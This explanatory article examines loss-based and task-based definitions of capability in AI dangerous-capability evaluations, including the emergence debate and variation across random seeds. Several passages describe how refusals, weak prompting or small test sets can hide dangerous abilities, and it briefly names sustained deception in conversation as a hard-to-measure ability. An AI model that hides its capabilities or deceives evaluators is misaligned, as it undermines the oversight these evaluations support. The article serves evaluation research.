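# Loss-based and task-based definitions of capability in AI safety evaluations

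## What does it mean to define a capability by loss or by task?

A language model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as translating a contract, finding a flaw in software or explaining how to grow a virus. AI companies and public institutes run safety evaluations to find out which models have capabilities that could help someone do serious harm. These evaluations need a definition of having a capability, and there are two main candidates. On a loss-based definition, a model has a capability when its loss, a measure of prediction error, is low enough on relevant text. On a task-based definition, it has the capability when it completes relevant tasks often enough. A model can meet one definition and not the other, so the choice between them may affect whether it is released.

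### Loss, perplexity and compression

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the system draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. To measure loss, an evaluator takes a text that already exists and records how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

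$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits using base-2 logarithms, and the mean loss is 2 bits. With natural logarithms, the same mean loss is about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, or equally 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here it is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, so if the model generated text by sampling from its own probabilities, it would produce exactly this text about once in 64 attempts.

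The three losses add up to 6 bits, which is also the length of the text after compression. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, using a method called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the piece that belongs to the token that occurs. It then divides that piece in the same way for the next token. After three tokens, the remaining interval has a width of 1/64. Each binary digit halves the range, so six digits identify the interval. Rounding can add a bit or two to a whole message, but not to each token. A receiver with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text. Probable tokens shrink the interval less, so they take fewer bits to store than surprising ones.

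Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Counting the model's parameters as part of the compressed file raises Llama 2's figure above 1,400%. This matters for saving disk space, but an evaluator only wants to know how well the model predicts. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that the loss already gives the compression rate, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the encoder.

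Per-token figures are hard to compare across models because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose the three tokens above cover 12 bytes of text, and a second model splits the same 12 bytes into four tokens but also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The second model's loss is 1.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 2.8, both lower than the first model's, even though the two models predict the text equally well. Bits per byte corrects for this, since both models need 6 bits for 12 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. On the same scale, Llama 2's result on Wikipedia is about 0.71 bits per byte.

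Loss also depends on how predictable the text is. No model can average below about 3.3 bits per token over the long run on a list of random digits, with one token per digit. But 2 bits per token would be a poor result on the alphabet in its usual order. A loss threshold is therefore meaningful only for a specified text.

### Three kinds of loss

Aggregate loss is the average loss over a broad sample, usually held-out text similar to the pretraining data. It fairly summarizes how well a model predicts in general, but it can hide large changes in performance on rare kinds of text. If virology laboratory protocols make up one in 10,000 tokens of the sample, and the model's loss on them drops from 3 bits per token to 1, aggregate loss falls by only 0.0002 bits per token.

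Domain loss is the loss on text from a single subject, such as virology, and would clearly show an improvement on that subject. But virology papers also contain author names, citation formats and stock abstract phrases. Domain loss weights all tokens equally, so a model can lower it by learning virologists' writing conventions without learning to do any of their work.

Reference-solution loss is closer to a task-based measure. The evaluator prompts the model with a problem and measures loss only on a solution known to be correct. That loss gives the probability that the model will produce the solution word for word. If the total loss is 6 bits, the probability is 1/64. Other correct answers may exist, so the model's success rate is at least 1/64 when it samples from its unmodified probabilities. The actual rate can be much higher. A 300-token solution with a loss of only 0.1 bits per token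 has a total loss of 30 bits, so the chance of that exact wording is about one in a billion, yet the model might solve the problem most of the time in other words. Aggregate loss and domain loss do not provide even a lower bound, because the text they score is not the answer to a problem.

### Tasks, pass rates and elicitation

For a task-based definition, the evaluator needs problems and a rule for what counts as solving them. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed-ended tasks, where the model picks from set options, from open-ended ones, where it must produce something new, perhaps over many steps. An evaluator measuring loss supplies the correct text at every position, but in an open-ended task the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil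 everything after it.

A single attempt is weak evidence of whether a model has a capability. A failure may come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misreads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. A success may also be luck, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only when the probability of success reaches a chosen level. This definition leaves open what the level should be. For a dangerous task it may have to be low, because an attacker who can recognise a correct answer and retry freely will turn a 1/64 chance per attempt into a chance of about 63.5% over 64 independent attempts. A model that crosses the chosen level may also seem to have gained an ability all at once (researchers call such abilities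 emergent).

Pass rates depend heavily on how the model was made and how people use it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the objective is the loss itself. In post-training, developers refine this base model by rewarding something other than the prediction of ordinary text, for instance answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

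Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model can give. An evaluator may rewrite the prompt, add worked examples, connect the model to a search engine or a code interpreter, allow it more computation, or fine-tune it on similar problems. A pass rate is hard to interpret without a description of this effort. Zero successes after a month of fine-tuning is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than zero successes after an afternoon of casual prompting.

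### Capability and propensity

Dangerous-capability evaluations inform decisions about risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk assessment as an effort to understand how severe and how likely a harm is. Evaluators test for abilities in areas such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and autonomous AI research. Developers then use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, often by comparing them with capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Sometimes an evaluation has to show that a model lacks an ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

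Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware but nearly always declines has the capability and a low propensity to use it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. For capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

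Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the model goes from failure to success as ability increases. The chance of success is one half when θ = b and always rises with θ. Because the chance also depends on difficulty, a pass rate alone is a poor measure of ability. A model that passes 40% of hard items can have a higher θ than one that passes 90% of easy items.

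Too much or too little of a propensity can hurt performance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both do worse on average. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a band of propensity within which success is likely. If the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capability. In their experiments on six model families, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. This research is still at an early stage. The original study had scoring rubrics for four propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the set.

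### The conditional account

How an evaluator should interpret a model's refusal depends on what it means to say that the model "can" do a task. Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human ability to address this question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their conditional account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

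Each part of the formula addresses a problem with judging capability only by observed success. "Reliably" excludes a program that prints random tokens, which will eventually print any answer. "Would" allows for an ability hidden by bad conditions, since an expert at spotting forged vases may be fooled in poor light. "Tried" excludes coincidental success. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the output is correct, but the model has not added the numbers.

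Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task when that is the best explanation of the output, which doesn't require attributing a will to the model. They propose a behavioural test for this. In an addition problem, for example, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures how often the rest succeed under various prompts, sampling methods and other background conditions. The model has the capability if its attempts succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions.

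A raw pass rate combines how often the model tries with how often its attempts succeed, which the conditional account treats separately. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. Its pass rate is 8%, but its success rate when it tries is 80%. The success rate is the relevant figure for capability, though ten attempts are weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. A task-based definition comes close to the conditional account only if the evaluator searches hard for favourable conditions and separates refusals from failed attempts.

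Loss involves no attempt in this sense, since the evaluator supplies the text and the model only assigns probabilities to it. Aggregate and domain loss directly measure one capability, predicting text of a certain kind. Evaluators must infer whether the model could also carry out the procedures that the text describes. Reference-solution loss is more closely tied to the account because of how Harding and Sharadin amend it in response to an objection. If safety training ensured that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a harmful task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can. They therefore add that the action must be practically available to the model, which depends on the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. Reference-solution loss measures the probability of one such output. It can also reveal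 knowledge behind a refusal, because a model may assign almost no probability to the opening of a forbidden answer but still predict the rest well once the evaluator supplies the opening.

Memorisation can make both loss and task performance unreliable evidence of capability. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset for testing causal reasoning. A model that has memorised a test can have a low loss on the answers and a high pass rate without the ability the test is meant to measure.

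### Missed dangers and false alarms

A measure can mislead in two ways. It misses a danger if it places a model below the chosen level when a user or attacker could create conditions under which the model would reliably succeed. It raises a false alarm if it places a model above that level when nobody could create such conditions. These conditions depend on how people can access the model. For example, a perfect content filter would stop a chatbot from delivering harmful answers but leave the underlying model's ability intact. A warning about that model would be a false alarm for the filtered service, but correct if somebody stole the model's parameters.

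Task tests can understate or overstate what a model can do, and both errors are harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so tests can miss dangers. But Bengio and colleagues also observe that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark.

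When the two definitions disagree, either one may be misleading. Suppose a model has a low loss on the reference solution for a dangerous procedure but has never completed the procedure in a test. The tests may have missed a dangerous capability because the prompts were weak or the model refused. Or the low loss may be a false alarm, because the model memorised the solution or can predict each step well only when given the correct previous steps. To find out, the evaluator has to re-evaluate the model with stronger elicitation and with new versions of the problem that it cannot have seen.

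## Can the choice of metric create a sudden jump?

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss and task success can follow very different courses as models grow. When developers add computation, data and parameters in the right proportions, aggregate loss falls so steadily that they can forecast it with a fitted formula, or scaling law. Success on a single task can be much less regular. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, released in 2020, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved fewer than 1% of three-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version solved 80%.

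Three-digit addition is harmless, but a harmful ability could appear in the same way. A developer might test a small model, find no harmful ability, then train a larger model and release it without knowing what it can do. Ganguli and colleagues considered the smooth curve and the abrupt one compatible. A single task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

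*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the training compute and without the redesign they had suggested.

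Both papers describe models from 2020 to 2022, which current systems have long surpassed. The worry they raised remains, though, and it depends partly on whether the jumps came from the models or from how they were scored.

### From per-token loss to an exact answer

Under exact matching, a 100-token answer counts as correct only if all 100 tokens are correct. As explained earlier, the total loss on a reference answer determines the chance that the model samples exactly that answer:

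$$P(\text{exact answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) = e^{-nL}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *L* is the mean loss in nats. The formula doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account. For a 100-token answer it gives these results:

| Mean loss (nats per token) | Probability per token (geometric mean) | Chance of the exact answer |
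|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 82% |

The probability per token rises by less than five percentage points, while the chance of a correct answer goes from almost nothing to more than four in five. The success rate depends only on the product *nL*, so a 1,000-token answer needs a tenth of the loss to reach the same rate. A longer answer therefore delays the rise in success but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic loss axis, because going from 1% to 80% takes a roughly 21-fold fall in loss at any length.

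GPT-3's addition results are close to what the formula would give for a steady improvement. A success rate of 8% corresponds to a total loss of about 2.5 nats, and 80% to about 0.22. If total loss followed a power law through those two points, the 6-billion-parameter model's success rate would be about 0.6%, which fits the observed figure of under 1%. This is only a rough check, since it treats all sums as equally hard. It also doesn't explain why loss on the sums would have fallen about elevenfold while the number of parameters rose about thirteenfold, which is far faster than aggregate loss falls.

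The calculation assumes that the model samples at temperature 1, drawing tokens from its unmodified probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. If every token of the reference answer had a probability of 95.1%, the model would produce the answer every time at temperature 0, instead of 0.7% of the time. But if the same mean loss came from 99 certain tokens and one very unlikely token, the model would fail every time. On any one problem, temperature 0 turns a gradual change in probability into a sudden switch from failure to success. Multiple-choice scores work similarly, because they depend only on which option the model ranks first.

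The other main assumption is that only one answer is acceptable. When several are acceptable, the success rate is the sum of their probabilities. Fifty acceptable answers, each with a total loss of 5 nats, would give a success rate of about 34%. Correcting errors can raise the success rate even more. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 4.9% of 100 steps but corrects nine mistakes in ten. If mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing without a remaining error is about 61%, compared with 0.7% without corrections.

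Averaging loss over a benchmark can also give a misleading success rate. If half the problems have a total loss of zero and half have a total loss of 10 nats, the mean is 5 nats. The formula converts that mean to a success rate of 0.7%, but the actual rate is 50%. An evaluator should apply the formula to each problem and then average the resulting probabilities.

### Scoring the same outputs in two ways

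*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses a version of this calculation to argue that many reported jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Its version does treat tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges is false but considers close enough for the purpose. The paper compares accuracy, which requires every token to be right, with token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. If the output has wrong tokens but no missing or extra ones, the four rows of the table above correspond to about 4.9, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2 wrong tokens. These numbers decline in step with the loss, with no sudden jump.

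Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy jumped at the largest model size when the answer had four or five digits, but the improvement looked smooth when the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance.

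Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that small test sets made weak models look completely incapable. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-item test. A test would need about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. When they generated more test problems, every model did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as their calculation predicted. The finding about test size matters for safety testing even if one rejects the argument about metrics, because a model with a low but real success rate can score zero on a few dozen dangerous tasks.

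The evidence that the improvement is smooth is less convincing. Only four models were tested, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so nobody can tell what happens in between. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves and question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

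Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They think a tenfold gain that ends near 100% is still a jump. The logarithmic scale shows early progress that a forecaster would want to see, but someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets 1% of them right.

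### The BIG-Bench survey and the vision experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They reasoned that if jumps came from the models, a task should show one under any reasonable metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only when the model puts the most probability on the correct option.

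The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most of the scores came from them, most of the jumps would too, whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test of the cause on LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available. They took tasks with a jump under multiple-choice grade and scored them again with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The jumps disappeared, although by Berti and colleagues' count the test covered only three tasks.

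To find the possible jumps under 5 of 39 metrics, Schaeffer and colleagues used an emergence score, which they took from earlier work on BIG-Bench. For models in order of size with results $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the score is

$$E = \pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a positive sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The score compares the whole range of results with the typical step between neighbouring models. Schaeffer and colleagues don't state a cut-off for counting a result as emergent. Berti and colleagues take it to be 100, which they consider too strict, and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. They give the example of four models that achieve 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, the middle one is 10, and the range is 85, so the score is only 8.5 despite the leap at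 the end.

The cut-off is not the only problem with the score. Four models that achieve 1%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 2% would score 10, higher than the series that ends at 90%. The score depends heavily on how flat the results are among the smaller models, and indicates little about whether the final gain is large enough to matter. A low score is therefore poor evidence that no important jump occurred. This weakens the finding about 5 metrics out of 39, but not the hand-annotated list or the LaMDA comparison, because neither relies on the score to show that a jump went away.

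In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, that share rose abruptly for some cut-offs. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. With groups of five and independent errors, a network that is right half the time would succeed on 3% of groups, and one right 90% of the time would succeed on 59%.

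These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this limit and write that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in a publicity article from Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the researchers' university, where he suggested that people could perhaps put aside the concern about unpredictable emergent capabilities.

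### When the threshold is real

Even if the choice of metric creates the jump, that metric may be the one that matters. Suppose a dangerous procedure has 20 steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, will complete the procedure about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, the completion rate is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. An evaluator who gives credit for each correct step will record a gentle improvement from 80% to 99%, but for someone who wants to carry out the procedure, the model will have gone from useless to reliable.

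*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the scoring rule as part of the definition of an ability, along with the set of questions and the series of models being compared. On this view, adding correctly and adding almost correctly are separate abilities. One may appear abruptly while the other improves smoothly, and neither result shows that the other is an illusion. Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) raise a related doubt about the mirage argument, because it is unclear whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability.

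All-or-nothing scoring isn't always right for measuring harm either. An expert who can find and fix one bad step will get most of the benefit from a procedure whose other 19 steps are good, so partial credit may be a better guide for that user. Some harms also have no threshold. A slightly more convincing scam message will probably fool slightly more people. The evaluator has to decide who might use the model and what they need from it, and then choose a metric to match. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study that tested whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

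### What smooth loss can and cannot forecast

A pass rate of zero can hide progress, which is the part of the mirage argument that is useful for safety. Wei and colleagues had already found this when they measured loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA. Loss improved with scale even among models trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations, whose task scores were close to chance. An evaluator tracking loss would have known that the models were getting better at the tasks well before the scores rose.

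We can know that a model is improving without knowing when it will succeed. Wei and colleagues say that their analysis can't be used to predict the scale at which an ability will appear. The formula for exact answers shows one reason. For a 100-token answer, a forecast loss of 0.04 nats per token implies a success rate of 1.8%, and a forecast of 0.02 implies 14%. An error that would look trivial on a plot of loss therefore changes the expected success rate more than sevenfold. Loss may also level off. If it does so at 0.05, the model will keep producing the exact answer less than 1% of the time.

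Wei and colleagues measured loss only on tasks where scores had jumped, so their results don't show how well a falling loss predicts a jump. If loss falls just as steadily on tasks where scores stay flat, it is a poor predictor of which abilities will appear. Scale is also an unreliable predictor. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

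This kind of forecast also requires someone to have thought of the task and written a correct answer. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei notes that researchers haven't tested every possible task. Some worrying abilities, such as keeping up a deception over a long conversation, have no single correct text on which to measure loss. An ability that improved gradually can still surprise a developer if nobody was measuring it.

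Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason for developers to measure loss or partial success alongside pass rates, and to use much larger test sets when successes are rare. It is no reason to think that an ability is less dangerous once a model has it, because a model that completes a harmful task 80% of the time does so whether or not its loss declined smoothly. The argument also doesn't explain every reported jump, since Wei and colleagues found that performance on three BIG-Bench tasks still rose sharply under metrics that award partial credit.

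## Do some jumps remain when the metric is smooth?

If a scoring rule creates a jump, a metric that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities should remove it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* and plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Loss is the better guide to how much a model has learned, because two models of the same size can have very different losses if one has trained on much more text.

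Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested checkpoints (saved copies) about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On all 12 test datasets, models with equal loss got about equal scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

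On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level), a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the delay, because scores on a reading test with nearly the same format as MMLU improved from the start.

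### The tipping point under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, just as accuracy did. The second, the Brier score (here the sum of the squared errors over all four options), improved before that threshold, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

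But a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answers. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average (lower is better), while a model that always puts 25% on every option scores 0.75. Neither identifies the right answer better than chance, and the second scores better only because it is less overconfident. In Du and colleagues' experiment, models did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold. Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues used to make jumps disappear, and that only the largest model there beat guessing. This claim is less secure than their experimental result because it depends on an assumption about how the earlier scores were normalised.

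They make a similar objection to a study by Xia and colleagues, which found that loss on the correct options fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But loss on the wrong options fell too, and the two diverged only near the end of training. A model can get better at predicting exam-like text without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who tracks reference-solution loss should also track loss on plausible wrong solutions.

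Scores rose gradually past the 2.2 threshold, so it marks a bend in the curve rather than a jump. A developer who tested checkpoints often would see mediocre results before good ones. The flat stretch before the threshold is a harder problem, because a model that is about to improve gets the same score as one that is far from improving.

Some of the flat stretch may come from the test format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when one model became able to retrieve facts during training. The model could typically complete a sentence with a fact by 70,000 training steps and answer an open question by 85,000, but it needed 99,000 steps for multiple choice. Even a smooth metric can't detect knowledge that the model can't yet express in the test's format. Zhao therefore recommends varying the prompts, splitting the test by difficulty, and changing the metric before calling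 an ability emergent. But format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' result, because GSM8K isn't multiple choice and had the same threshold.

### Does a loss threshold make forecasting easier?

Du and colleagues propose to define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Read literally, this covers almost everything a model learns, because every model starts training with a high loss and no abilities. Their mathematical version is more useful:

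$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, zero means guessing, and *f* rises as loss falls. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss follows a scaling law in the number of parameters *N*, and the ability appears when

$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and $N_0$ and α are fitted constants.

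This helps a developer who has already seen one model cross the threshold. Other models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture should cross at about the same loss, including small models that train for a long time, which a limit based on size would miss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found much the same pattern in toy models that learned to recall and continue sequences, except that the smallest model acquired one of the abilities at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

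The definition is far less helpful for an ability that no model has shown. The formula requires η, which can't be estimated from scores in the flat stretch. Du and colleagues found the value 2.2 by training models past it. Even a decent estimate of η would leave a wide range of possible model sizes. If α is 0.08 and the gap between η and $L_\infty$ turns out to be 10% smaller than expected, the model needs about 3.7 times as many parameters. The value of η also can't be carried over to models with a different tokenizer or training text. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict every ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

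Fine-tuning may extract some information from the flat stretch. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on tasks including MMLU and GSM8K. According to the summary in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning made the abilities appear in less capable models, and more fine-tuning data moved the threshold further. Extrapolating that shift made it possible to predict from small models whether an ability would emerge with up to four times more compute. Like forecasting from loss, the method works only for tasks that someone has already identified. The shift also means that the threshold η depends on the level of elicitation, so an attacker who fine-tunes a model may find the ability at a higher loss than a tester who only prompts it.

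### Same recipe, different outcomes

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, but training involves chance because a random seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to find out how much the seed matters.

In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes, some models generalised well to the longer sums, others did badly, and few fell in between. A series of progressively larger models could show either steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

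Exact-match scoring of 40-digit sums might create such clusters by itself, so Zhao and colleagues used a continuous equivalent, the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer, averaged over the problems. The two clusters remained under this measure, which is a demanding test of the idea that jumps come from metrics. It changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but it still reflects that one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, which an average over all digits would partly hide.

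As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The only real discontinuity across all the runs came at three layers, where a cluster of highly successful models appeared at once. No model with fewer layers succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a developer with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

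Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with two small Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, and did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller models split into two groups, one with almost 0% accuracy and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around or above 25%.

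The loss on MMLU answers also split into clusters, but the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so aggregate loss didn't reveal the split. This qualifies Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means equal performance, which may hold only far from a threshold. The Qwen experiment only partly imitates independent training runs, however, and its clusters largely reflect answer format, because a score near 0% means that the model didn't produce a valid option.

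*PolyPythias* (2025) gives some reason to think that ordinary pretraining is less erratic. It trained language models at five sizes, using ten seeds for each, and found largely stable results with some exceptions. However, ten seeds are too few to rule out rare outcomes.

For a developer who trains one large model, the main consequence is that forecasts from smaller models can mislead. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in 10% of runs at a small size, 40% at a medium size and 90% at a large size. A developer with one run at each size has a 49% chance of finding the ability only in the large model. That would look like a sharp threshold, even though the probability rose across all three sizes and some small models would already have the ability. Repeating the small runs would help, but the developer would need 59 of them, all without the ability, to be 95% confident that it appears in fewer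 than 5% of runs at that size.

Random variation between training runs doesn't undermine a test of the finished model, because that model's parameters are fixed. But the result applies only to that model, so a model retrained from a new seed needs its own evaluation, even if nothing else has changed.

### Abrupt gains inside a smooth average

These clusters seem hard to square with the smooth decline in aggregate loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both could be true. They suppose that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful pieces first. The share of predictions that benefit from the *k*th piece is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If every piece saves the same amount of loss each time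 it is useful, then after *n* pieces the remaining reducible loss is proportional to the total for the pieces not yet learned:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law, the same shape as an ordinary scaling law, even though the model learns each piece in one step. The steps are too small to see. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of open language models. At that value, learning one more piece after the first 1,000 would lower a model's reducible loss by only about 0.008%.

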